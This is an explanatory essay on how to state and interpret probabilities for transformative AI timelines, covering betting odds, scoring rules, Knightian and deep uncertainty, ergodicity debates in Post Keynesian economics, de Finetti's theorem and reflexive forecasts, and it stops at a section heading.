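# How to state probabilities for transformative AI under deep uncertainty

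## What does a probability for transformative AI mean, and what makes the uncertainty deep?

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation about as much as the industrial revolution did. No technology of this kind has arrived before, yet researchers, companies and forecasting platforms publish probabilities for when it will. These forecasts, called timelines, spread probability over many possible dates, though people often quote only one. A separate forecast covers how fast events move during takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Two people can agree on the date but disagree about whether takeoff will last months or decades.

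Every such number depends on a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a common one. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later reported that most people who met this definition misunderstood it. Karnofsky had also offered a more detailed version, which any one of three developments would satisfy:

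- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- AI that could do, at a cost similar to human wages, the jobs that made up most full-time employment or most wages in 2016;
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition.

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the first development by 2036, and a further 10% to worlds where only the second or third has happened by then. Her probability is 20% for "AI that can do science unaided" and 30% for transformative AI, and the two figures differ only because the definitions do. Karnofsky's own forecasts show how easily a reader can miss a change in definition. In 2016 he gave at least 10% to transformative AI within twenty years. Five years later, his *Forecasting transformative AI* gave more than 10% by 2036, which looks like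 the same forecast, but by then he meant AI that automates essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. That is close to the first item on the old list alone, so the later claim is stronger.

### A probability as a betting price

A 30% chance of rain can summarise a record of similar days. Transformative AI has no such record, so its probability has to mean something else. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* describes a similar case in medicine, in which a surgeon gave the first heart-transplant patient a 70% chance of survival with no earlier operations to go on. The 70% was a subjective probability, or credence, which is a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

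Betting gives the probability scale its meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2040 and nothing otherwise. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 40 cents, her credence is 0.4, or odds of 3 to 2 against. Real bets measure credence poorly here because the event may change what the winnings are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a man who bet during the 1999 solar eclipse that the world would end, with a payout of a million pounds. The usual fix is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not she would place the bet, and to count the prize in units of value to her instead of money.

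Betting prices also show why credences have to be consistent with each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone gives 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial. A bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on each, for $1.02 in all. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The same mistake can be harder to notice in timelines. A forecaster who answers three questions on different days might give 30% to arrival before 2035, 30% to arrival between 2035 and 2049, and 50% to arrival before 2050. At those prices, she would buy the first two tickets for 60 cents in all and sell the third for 50, losing ten cents whether or not transformative AI arrives before 2050.

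Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: none is negative, a certainty gets 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a person's credences break these axioms, a set of bets she considers fair can guarantee her a loss, but no finite set of such bets can do so if her credences are coherent. An incoherent person could avoid the loss by declining to bet. But Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who sketched the argument in the 1920s, thought the fault was that her choices would depend on how someone presented the options, and declining to bet does not fix that.

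However, coherence is a weak requirement, and a person can meet it while holding wild views. It rules out certain combinations of probabilities but doesn't determine which of the remaining combinations anyone should believe.

### Reading a distribution

Here is an invented timeline, made at the start of 2027 for Karnofsky's broad definition.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
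| 2027–2030 | 12% | 12% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 37% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 52% |
| 2041–2050 | 16% | 68% |
| 2051–2075 | 15% | 83% |
| 2076–2100 | 7% | 90% |
| After 2100 | 4% | 94% |
| Never | 6% | 100% |

The distribution's mode, the period with the most probability per year, is 2031–2035, at five percentage points a year. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which happens during 2040 if each row spreads its probability evenly. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, in 2030, to the 90th, at the end of 2100. The headlines "most likely in the early 2030s" and "even odds by 2040" can therefore report the same belief, and both leave out the long tail.

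"Never" needs its own row. If it has any probability, the average arrival year does not exist. If the forecaster moved six points from 2051–2075 to "never", her running total would stop at 88%, and the 80% interval would have no upper end. Some forecasters avoid this by assuming that transformative AI will arrive at some point, which can shift the median a long way. If another forecaster gives 40% to "never" and spreads the other 60% evenly over the sixty years from 2027, her median is the end of 2076. If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive, her median is the end of 2056.

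### Grading a forecast

A person's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, and well calibrated if they match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen. Calibration is a useful but incomplete check. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy note, citing the philosopher James Joyce, says that one set of credences can be better calibrated than another that gives higher probabilities to everything true and lower ones to everything false.

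One forecaster can be better calibrated than another and still be less accurate. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast ten yes-or-no questions, five of which turn out "yes". Anna says 50% every time, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which answers will be "yes". Ben says 80% for the five that turn out "yes" and 20% for the other five. His calibration is worse, since the things he called 80% likely happened every time, but each of his numbers is closer to the truth than hers.

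A scoring rule assigns a score to each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Anna scores 0.25 on every question, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are equal, and Ben scores 0.04. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q.

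The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It also gives her the best expected score when she reports her actual probability, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who gave it zero would score infinity. The choice of rule therefore matters for an event without precedent, where much of the argument is about how small a small probability should be.

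Neither rule is much use for judging forecasters on a single event. Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, they score 0.49 and 0.81; if it does not, they score 0.09 and 0.01. One of them will look better, but a single result is weak evidence of who reasoned better.

### Knight, Keynes and Savage

Economists have long disputed whether every uncertainty can be given a number. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, explains that for Knight, a person can calculate a probability from the symmetry of a fair die, or count frequencies in a large class of similar cases, as an insurer does. When neither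 method is available, she can only form an "estimate", and Knight denied that estimates have the same standing as probabilities. Transformative AI is uncertain in Knight's sense because it has neither a die's symmetry nor a class of similar cases that everyone accepts.

John Maynard Keynes took a similar position in a 1937 article, which Zappia quotes. He contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention, and wrote that for matters of the second kind there was no scientific basis for "any calculable probability whatever". Zappia doubts the common reading that probability therefore has nothing to offer in such cases. Keynes's earlier *Treatise on Probability* allowed for probabilities without numerical values, only some of which a person can rank against each other, so "calculable" in 1937 may have meant only "numerical".

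The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the reply that most economists came to accept. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he started from choices. Ramsey had already shown the basic move. Suppose someone is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that gives her B if event X happens and C if it does not. Then her probability for X is

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

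where u is the value she puts on each outcome. If B is worth 10 to her, C is worth 0 and A is worth 4, her probability for X is 0.4, whether or not she has ever thought of it as a number. Savage proved a general result. If a person's preferences among all available acts satisfy certain consistency axioms, exactly one probability function, paired with a scale of values, represents her as always choosing the act with the highest expected value. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires her to ignore any circumstances in which two acts would turn out the same. *Uncertainty goes mainstream*, the published version of Zappia's paper, traces how economists extended this from games of chance to situations nobody had experienced before, such as investment in research and development.

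Savage's theorem does not quite refute Knight, who asked what could justify a probability. The theorem shows only that someone who chooses consistently acts as if she had one. Two people with the same evidence could satisfy every axiom while one gives transformative AI by 2040 a probability of 5% and the other 80%, and the theorem provides no way to judge which of them is closer to the truth.

Savage's and Keynes's views conflict more directly over the axiom that a person can rank any two acts. Suppose a person can choose between a prize if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She may be unable to say which she prefers, whether 30 of the balls are red or 50, and yet not be indifferent. This is a lapse by Savage's standard, but by Keynes's it may be an accurate report of her evidence. Some later theorists would represent her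 beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Deep uncertainty and its levels

Researchers who advise on floods, energy and infrastructure call problems of this sort deeply uncertain. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its main inputs, or how to value the possible outcomes. A question can therefore be deeply uncertain even when one forecaster feels quite sure of her distribution, because equally informed people may reject the model behind it.

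In the opening chapter of a 2019 handbook on decisions under deep uncertainty, Marchau, Walker and their co-authors grade uncertainty on a scale from full determinism to total ignorance.

| Level | The future | Model of the system | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One clear enough future | One, deterministic | A point estimate |
| 2 | Alternative futures with probabilities | One, with chance built in | A confidence interval |
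| 3 | A few plausible futures, no probabilities | A few | A limited range |
| 4a | Many plausible futures | Many | A wide range |
| 4b | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Their everyday examples are rubbish collection for Level 1, the choice of a supermarket queue for Level 2 and an umbrella left in the car for Level 3. They reserve the term "deep uncertainty" for Level 4. The range of rival models puts transformative AI at Level 4a or beyond, although parts of the question, such as next year's spending on computer chips, may be much lower. Anyone who publishes a single timeline is treating transformative AI as a Level 2 problem.

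Deep uncertainty does not mean that forecasters should stay silent. Marchau and Walker describe the same dispute in climate research, where many hold that the science cannot support reliable probabilities for future climates, and others answer that if experts decline to give any, less informed people will supply their own. Karnofsky took a middle course in a 2016 post. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and called that view moderately robust. He then gave a figure of at least 1% and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would support it. The second figure indicates how far he thought more evidence might move him, which the 10% alone could not.

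### Four sources of doubt

There are several kinds of uncertainty, and they call for different remedies. In *Don't know, can't know* (2011), David Spiegelhalter and Hauke Riesch distinguish uncertainty about events, about a model's parameters and about the model itself. They add two kinds that lie outside any model, which are inadequacies the modeller acknowledges and inadequacies nobody knows of. Four categories are enough for timelines, and a toy forecast shows how they differ. Suppose transformative AI arrives once some measured ability has doubled N times, and each doubling takes d months.

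The first source of uncertainty is chance in the world. Even someone who knew that N was 9 and d averaged 6 would be somewhat off in predicting 54 months, because a lucky discovery or an earthquake near a chip factory would move the date. Studying the trend further would not remove this variation.

Unknown inputs create a different kind of uncertainty. If N could be anything from 6 to 12 and d anything from 4 to 8, arrival is between 24 and 96 months away. Better measurement narrows this range, and a forecaster can compute how much each input contributes to it.

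The formula itself may be wrong. Doublings may slow down, or the ability that researchers measure may not be the one that transforms an economy. In either case, no values of N and d give the right answer, and more data on d can make the forecaster more confident in a date that comes from the wrong formula.

The last source of uncertainty is possibilities nobody has listed. The handbook's example of neglected uncertainty is the Channel Tunnel, where most passenger forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry operators. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel was still carrying fewer people than forecast. Once somebody thought of these two factors, an analyst could have added them to a model as ordinary unknown inputs. Before anyone thinks of such a factor, a forecaster can only reserve some probability for surprises, and she has no data for deciding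 how much.

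## Does a nonergodic future make these probabilities meaningless?

Some economists think that events nobody foresaw are a normal part of economic life, and that probabilities for distant, important events are therefore worth little. The economist Paul Davidson argued this for decades. *Paul Davidson (1930-2024) and the Founding of Post Keynesian Economics* (Galbraith, Palley and Vernengo, 2024) credits him with sticking to Keynes's ideas when they were out of fashion. Davidson restated Keynes's doubts about "calculable probability" with a term from physics. In his view, the economy is nonergodic, so neither past frequencies nor anyone's degrees of belief are a reliable guide to the most important parts of its future. If he was right, the argument should apply at least as strongly to transformative AI, which would remake the economy.

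### What ergodicity is

Roughly, a process is ergodic if its time average equals its space average. A time average follows one thing through time. For example, a lottery player who wins $10, nothing and $50 on three Saturdays has won $20 a week on average. A space average covers many cases at once, like the average height of the pupils in a school. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011). When chance is involved, the "cases" are all the histories the process could have had.

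The exact definition starts with a set X of possible states. A measure μ gives each part of X a size, with 1 for the whole, and a rule T takes each state to the next. For a quantity f and a starting state x₀, the averages are

time average = lim (k → ∞) of (1/k) × [f(x₀) + f(Tx₀) + … + f(Tᵏ⁻¹x₀)]

space average = ∫ f dμ, over all of X.

The system is ergodic if the time average equals the space average for every f that has a space average and for almost all starting states. "Almost all" allows exceptions only if their total size is zero, like a line in a plane. The share of time an ergodic system spends in each region of X therefore equals that region's size. A nonergodic system splits into at least two regions of nonzero size with no route between them. Someone could watch a history in one region forever without learning the averages in another.

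The definition assumes that T leaves the sizes of regions unchanged. For a random process, the matching condition is stationarity, which means that the probability of any pattern does not depend on when someone starts watching. *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?* (Davidson, 2012) points out that a process must be stationary to be ergodic, but that stationarity is not enough. Predictability is a separate property from both stationarity and ergodicity.

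| Process | Stationary? | Ergodic? | Can an observer predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin, tossed every day | Yes | Yes | No |
| A light that is on every other day, with a random start | Yes | Yes | Fully, after one look |
| A card drawn once at random and shown every day | Yes | No | Fully, after one look |
| A savings balance that grows 3% a year | No | No | Fully |

The card is an extreme nonergodic case. If it is a king, every day in that history shows a king, but only one in thirteen possible histories has a king. The average over time therefore differs greatly from the average across histories, yet anyone who has seen the card can forecast what it will show tomorrow.

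An irreversible event doesn't by itself make a process nonergodic. A dead light bulb never works again, but if someone always replaces dead bulbs, the long-run average number used per year is the same in every history. Irreversible events cause nonergodicity only when they lead different histories to different long-run averages.

### An urn that makes its own future

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simple process of that kind. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After r reds in n draws, the urn holds r + 1 red balls out of n + 2, so the chance that the next ball is red is exactly

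(r + 1) / (n + 2).

The probability of a sequence of draws doesn't depend on the order of the colors. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In general, any particular order of r reds and n − r blues has probability r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(r!(n − r)!) such orders, so the chance of getting r reds in n draws is 1/(n + 1), whatever r is. In ten draws, for example, getting no reds and getting five reds each have probability 1/11.

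Over many draws, the share of reds settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average across all histories is one half, but a single history will almost certainly settle at some other value, so the process is nonergodic.

An observer can still forecast it well. If eight of the first ten draws are red, the next is red with probability 9/12, or 75%, and the long-run share of red has a 95% chance of ending up between 48% and 94%. If 75 of the first 100 are red, that range narrows to 66–83%. She learns where this history is heading, but not where it would have gone if the first few draws had come out differently.

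Suppose that after the hundredth draw someone quietly changes the rule, so that each ball goes back with one of the opposite colour. The share of reds then drifts towards one half in every history, whereas under the old rule the long-run share varied between histories. After another hundred draws the urn will be about 56% red on average, but a forecast from the first hundred draws would have put it near 75%. The formula that worked under the old rule fails under the new one, and the first hundred draws contained no sign of the change. The forecast depended on the rule staying the same, which is a different condition from ergodicity.

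### Davidson's argument

According to Davidson, an economist would ideally want a sample of data from the future to make a reliable statistical forecast. Since nobody can have one, he says, mainstream economists assume that the economy is ergodic, so that averages from past data also describe the future. He notes that Paul Samuelson thought economics had to make this assumption to be a science.

The assumption of ergodicity suits astronomy. Davidson's *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics*, written for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, uses the example of solar eclipses. Astronomers can predict eclipses to within seconds from past measurements, and nothing Congress or the United Nations does will change the dates. Economic outcomes, by contrast, depend on what people decide in the meantime.

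Davidson (1991), in *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?*, argued that many important choices involve "true" uncertainty, which theories based on probability cannot describe. *Classifying Decision-making Environments* sets out his three possible situations for a decision-maker:

- **Objective probability.** She believes that past frequencies are a reliable guide to the future, and her own probabilities match them.
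- **Subjective probability.** She has a degree of belief for every possible outcome, as in Savage's theory, whether or not these match any frequencies in the world.
- **True uncertainty.** She believes that unforeseeable changes will happen between her choice and its result. Whatever the past frequencies were, and whatever probabilities she could write down today, she thinks they carry no information about the outcome.

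A decision maker can face true uncertainty in two ways. She may be unable to list all the outcomes, or she may have too little evidence to assign a probability to every outcome on her list. Davidson drew support from Savage, who admitted that it was "utterly ridiculous" to expect anyone to plan for every possible state of the world and confined his theory to "small worlds" where a complete list is feasible. Kay (2022), in *Ergodicity*, also distinguishes small worlds from large ones. He treats the decision to raid Osama bin Laden's compound and Goldman Sachs's attempt to assess its own risks as large-world problems, in which people had to act although they could not resolve the uncertainty.

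Davidson also had a more basic objection to objective probabilities. A space average is taken over many cases, and economists have only one world economy. They can calculate a mean and standard deviation from its history, but without a collection of economies it is unclear what those numbers describe.

According to the summary in *Davidson on "Reality and Economic Theory"* (2013), Davidson's 1996 article *Reality and Economic Theory* divided theories into those that treat economic reality as immutable, so that people can only discover it, and those that treat it as "transmutable", so that human action partly creates it. He put Knight and Savage in the first group because he thought both described people with limited knowledge of a fixed reality. He put Keynes and the economist G. L. S. Shackle in the second. Shackle wrote about "crucial" choices, which change the conditions in which someone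 makes them, so that nobody can repeat the experiment. Founding a company that creates a new industry would be an example.

Davidson accepted that routine decisions might be safely ergodic and that some processes look ergodic for a while. But his conclusion about crucial decisions was very strong. In *Can future systemic financial risks be quantified?* (2009), he held that waves of defaults across a financial system can happen but that nobody can ever predict them.

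The Pólya urn shows a gap in this argument. Its long-run share of reds is not fixed at the start, and every draw permanently changes what follows, so the urn is transmutable in roughly Davidson's sense. Yet past draws still give an exact probability for the next one. To conclude that nothing today is informative about a future people are still creating, Davidson needs the rules themselves to change in ways nobody can foresee. His description of true uncertainty does include such changes, and they support his conclusion, but nonergodicity adds little to that support.

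### Objections from other Keynesians

Davidson's most persistent critic was the economist Rod O'Donnell, who agreed that uncertainty was central to Keynes but thought it came from the limits of human knowledge and ability. In *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty* (2014), O'Donnell argued that on Davidson's account people could never find out whether their world was ergodic. The definition uses averages over infinite time, and any finite record could be the start of either an ergodic or a nonergodic process. Voss (2016), in *How should the Post Keynesian School define "Uncertainty"?*, quotes him as calling claims on either side "unfalsifiable". O'Donnell later added that Davidson's followers needed to show that the world was nonergodic instead of assuming it. His *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016) also presents a simple ergodic model that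 lacks many of the properties Davidson had attributed to such systems.

*Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?* (Olesen, 2016) quotes Davidson's 2015 reply to this argument. If nobody could know anything about a process before the end of time, Davidson replied, astronomers would have no grounds for predicting eclipses, yet they predict them to the minute. Voss makes a similar point about expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. Olesen notes that O'Donnell told Davidson his argument was only about economics.

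The eclipse example is a good reply to the demand for certainty. Astronomers did not have to watch the sky forever, because they have a theory of how planets move and have tested it in many ways. But the example doesn't help Davidson show that the economy is nonergodic, since he has no comparable theory of when its rules will change. It also doesn't answer a more modest version of O'Donnell's argument, that a finite record can rule out changes that would already have shown up in it but not a change that is still to come. This is equally a problem for anyone who says a trend will continue or that it must break.

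*Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty* (Rosser, 2015) takes a position between them. Olesen reports that Rosser respected Davidson's long fight against the assumption that people know the true probabilities, but doubted that Keynes's own objection to it rested on anything like ergodicity. Keynes seems to have worried more about whether data from different periods were of the same kind. Rosser thought Keynesian uncertainty had two sources, the nature of the world and people's limited knowledge of it.

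Miguel Carrión Álvarez and Dirk Ehnts questioned whether ergodicity belonged in the debate. In the passages Olesen quotes, they say that only mathematical systems can be ergodic or nonergodic, and that an economy is not one. They also point out that a chaotic system can be "ergodic and yet uncertain".

For example, suppose we double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. From 0.3 the sequence goes 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. For almost every starting number, the sequence spends half its time below 0.5, so the process is ergodic. (Zero is an exception, because it stays at zero.) The rule involves no chance, but any error in measuring the starting number doubles at every step, so an error of one in a million grows as large as the whole range within 20 steps. An observer can therefore know the long-run averages perfectly and still have no idea where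 the number will be at step 30.

This matters for timelines because they concern the date of a particular event, which a forecaster could not determine from long-run averages alone, even if the world were ergodic.

### What makes it possible to learn from one history

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1930s what a forecaster has to assume to learn from a single sequence of events. A sequence is exchangeable for her if she gives the same probability to every reordering of it. The urn's draws are exchangeable, as the two probabilities of 1/12 illustrate. De Finetti's representation theorem applies to endless exchangeable sequences of yes-or-no events. It shows that her probabilities must be the same as if she believed that a coin with some fixed but unknown chance θ of "yes" was producing the sequence, and had a distribution F over the possible values of θ:

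P(r yeses and n − r noes in a given order) = ∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(θ).

For the Pólya urn, F spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the integral equals r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!, as before.

The theorem implies that, in at least one case, Davidson's distinction between a future that is already fixed and one that people are still creating makes no difference to the forecast. Suppose someone picks a value of θ at random, hides it, and then tosses a coin with that bias forever. Unlike in the urn, the long-run share exists before the first toss. But every sequence of results has the same probability under both processes, so no amount of data could distinguish them, and a forecaster should make the same predictions for both.

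The theorem also explains why nonergodicity does little harm to forecasts of the urn. For any fixed θ, the tosses are ergodic, and the share of reds tends to θ. The urn is a mixture of these ergodic processes, so any single history behaves like one of them, and we can learn which from a long enough record, provided that F did not rule it out from the start. Voss retells a story, possibly untrue, about a student of the Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller who rolled some cheap dice thousands of times and got too many fives and sixes. The holes drilled for the spots had shifted the dice's centres of gravity. The textbook probability of one sixth was wrong for those dice, but the student could learn this from the rolls because the dice stayed the same from one roll to the next.

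However, the forecaster must still judge whether the sequence is exchangeable and choose F. If she suspects that the rule might change after draw 100, she will not give 75 early reds followed by 25 blues the same probability as the same balls in a mixed order. The choice of F matters a great deal when data are scarce. If a Pólya urn starts with ten balls of each colour instead of one, eight reds in the first ten draws raise the chance of another red to 18/30, or 60%, compared with 75% for the original urn. Before the first draw, the forecast comes entirely from F. The same is true of a forecast for transformative AI unless the forecaster can break the question into parts that repeat, such as successive doublings in some measured ability.

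### Peters's separate complaint

The physicist Ole Peters uses "nonergodic" to make a different point about economics. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (*Nature Physics*, 2019), he objects that standard theories of choice treat the average over possible outcomes as if it were what one person experiences over time. The two can differ greatly when wealth grows or shrinks by a percentage.

In his well-known gamble, a player's wealth rises by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. The average gain per round is 5%, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, the mean wealth of players who started with $100 is about $13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players end up ahead, and the mean is so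 high because a few of them win enormous amounts.

Peters's gamble gives no reason to doubt probabilities, since the argument depends on the coin having a known 50% chance of landing heads. The argument is about how to use probabilities once we have them, and it gives a reason not to summarise a very unequal set of futures by their mean. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI multiplies world output a hundredfold by some date, and a 90% chance that output only doubles. Her mean forecast is nearly twelvefold growth, which is not close to either possibility.

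### A transition that happens once

Davidson and his critics were arguing about money, investment and unemployment, so applying their dispute to AI requires some care. By the strict definition, the arrival of transformative AI is nonergodic for anyone who gives some probability to it never arriving. If each year counts as 1 when transformative AI has arrived and 0 when it has not, and the transition does not reverse, then 94% of possible histories in the previous section's invented timeline have a long-run average of 1 and 6% have a long-run average of 0. The average across histories is 0.94, which differs from the long-run average of every individual history.

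This cannot make the 94% meaningless, because the same is true of whether a particular woman will ever have a heart attack. An insurer can give her a probability by looking at many other people. The difficulty with AI is that there is only one civilisation to observe, and it has not yet been through the transition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, note that nobody can check forecasters' records on artificial general intelligence for the same reason. (They define it as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is a test of ability and does not require the economy to have changed.)

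Path dependence adds to the difficulty. Davies (2002) wrote in *Two Cheers for This Year's Nobel Prize* that most processes with positive feedback are nonergodic, and that most interesting economic processes have a lot of positive feedback. AI research may well be one such process. Suppose two approaches compete, and each success attracts money, chips and students to the approach that produced it. As with the urn, early luck could decide which one dominates. A forecaster can still project the progress of the leading approach, but she would have much less reason to claim that AI was always going to develop this way, or to say how fast the abandoned approach would have progressed with the same support.

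### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues describe how an optimistic forecast can speed up development by attracting funding and talent, while a pessimistic one can reduce investment. Their historical example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies built it into their shared plans, and each firm expected to fall behind its competitors if it did not keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

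The financier George Soros calls this kind of feedback reflexivity, and in his essay for INET Davidson treated it as equivalent to giving up ergodicity. But Moore's law suggests that feedback can make a trend easier to predict, as long as people keep treating it as a target. Feedback causes trouble when a published forecast differs from the probability that results from publishing it. For example, if a forecaster thinks that publishing a probability p for transformative AI by 2040 will attract investment that makes the probability 0.2 + 0.5p, then publishing 20% would make it 30%, and her forecast would be too low. Publishing 40% would make it 40%, so that forecast would be correct.

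Sometimes no such number exists. Suppose instead that the chance is 50% if governments do nothing and 10% if they restrict research, which they will do whenever the published figure is above 30%. Any figure up to 30% is then too low, and any figure above 30% is too high. The two conditional probabilities are still clear, and she can publish both. Reflexivity is a reason to say how a forecast assumes people will react to it. It becomes a problem of Davidson's kind when nobody knows how they will react.

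### Which inferences survive

If a process is nonergodic, we can't infer the full range of possible histories from one history. AI progress over the past decade is evidence about the path the world is on, but it is very little evidence about how often a world like this one, run again from 1950, would have reached the same point by now. A long record also doesn't by itself justify treating a long-run frequency as the probability of the next event, because the process behind the record may change.

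A forecaster can still learn about the path the world is on if its rules last long enough for what she learns to stay useful. She can compare rival models by how well each predicted recent developments, and revise her credences as new results come in. Her probabilities for different dates must still be coherent. So a nonergodic process alone does not make her credences arbitrary, though they may still fall short of knowledge.

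Davidson's argument is much stronger where there is good reason to expect the rules to change, so it affects takeoff forecasts more than forecasts of arrival dates. A forecast of when AI will reach some threshold depends on today's patterns of investment and research roughly holding until then. A forecast of what happens afterwards covers a period in which AI systems may do most of the research, and there is no record of such a period. This difference is one of degree, because AI that speeds up research before the threshold would start changing the rules early, and some breaks of this kind may already be visible in trend data. But someone could reasonably trust a model's forecast of the next few years of AI progress while putting little weight on its takeoff forecast.

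## Can a subjective probability count as knowledge?

Suppose a forecaster says at the start of 2027, "There is a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years." Her credences are coherent, and she revises them as new results come in. Whether her statement counts as knowledge depends on what the 20% describes, and people use sentences like hers to make at least four different claims.

| What the 20% describes | What would make the claim true | How someone could check it |
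|---|---|---|
| A chance in the world | The world has a 20% tendency to produce transformative AI by 2032, as a fair coin has a 50% tendency to land heads | By rerunning history many times, which nobody can do |
| The evidence | Everything people know in 2027 supports arrival by 2032 to degree 0.2 | By arguing about what the evidence supports |
| Her state of mind | She thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it arrives | By asking her |
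| Her method | About a fifth of the events to which her method gives 20% happen | By looking at her record on other questions |

The claim about her state of mind is the easiest to know, but she could be sure of it while knowing nothing about AI. The claim about her method is an ordinary statistical one. She might know that it holds for elections, but that wouldn't tell her whether it holds for transformative AI. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about the other two claims.

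### De Finetti and Keynes

De Finetti thought that the first claim was a mistake. In the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) he wrote "Probability does not exist," meaning that it doesn't exist outside people's minds. A coin has a weight and a shape, but the 50% chance of heads is a belief held by someone who doesn't know how it will land. His representation theorem explains why people talk as if coins had unknown chances, but it applies to long sequences of similar events, and the arrival of transformative AI by 2032 is a single event. So for de Finetti, the forecaster's 20% can be honest and can later score well or badly, but there is no correct number for it to match, and another forecaster could say 80% on the same evidence without either of them being wrong about a fact.

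In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes argued that a probability can be known because it is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Just as premises can prove a conclusion, he thought they could partially support one, to a degree that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. On this view, a person who grasps the relation knows the probability, even if the conclusion turns out to be false. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such relations and suspected that nobody else could. He pointed out that no one pretends to be sure how probable even a simple claim like "this is red" makes another like "that is blue". The evidence about AI is far messier, so if Ramsey was right about the simple case, appealing to what the evidence "really" supports will not settle a dispute over whether the probability of transformative AI is 20% or 80%.

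Keynes also noticed that a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. New evidence can move a probability up or down, but either way it adds to what he called the weight of the argument. If an urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, the probability of drawing a white one is 1/2. If nobody knows the proportions, he thought the probability was still 1/2, but the argument for it had less weight. He was less clear about what weight measures. In some passages it is the amount of relevant evidence, and in others it is the balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. Suppose a study found that AI's effect on research depends on ten factors that no one has measured. The study would increase weight by the first definition because it adds evidence, but it might reduce weight by the second because it also reveals ignorance.

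The blogger Scott Alexander doesn't think a probability needs to convey how much evidence is behind it. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives 50% to heads for a fair coin, for a coin with a bias in an unknown direction, and for a mysterious process whose two outcomes are arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". In his view, the number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask. He compares this to answering "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, although only the first answer is supported by dozens of studies. This is reasonable in a conversation, but published forecasts often circulate without their authors, so someone who finds "20%" in a news story can't ask what evidence is behind it.

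### Coherent beliefs without reasons

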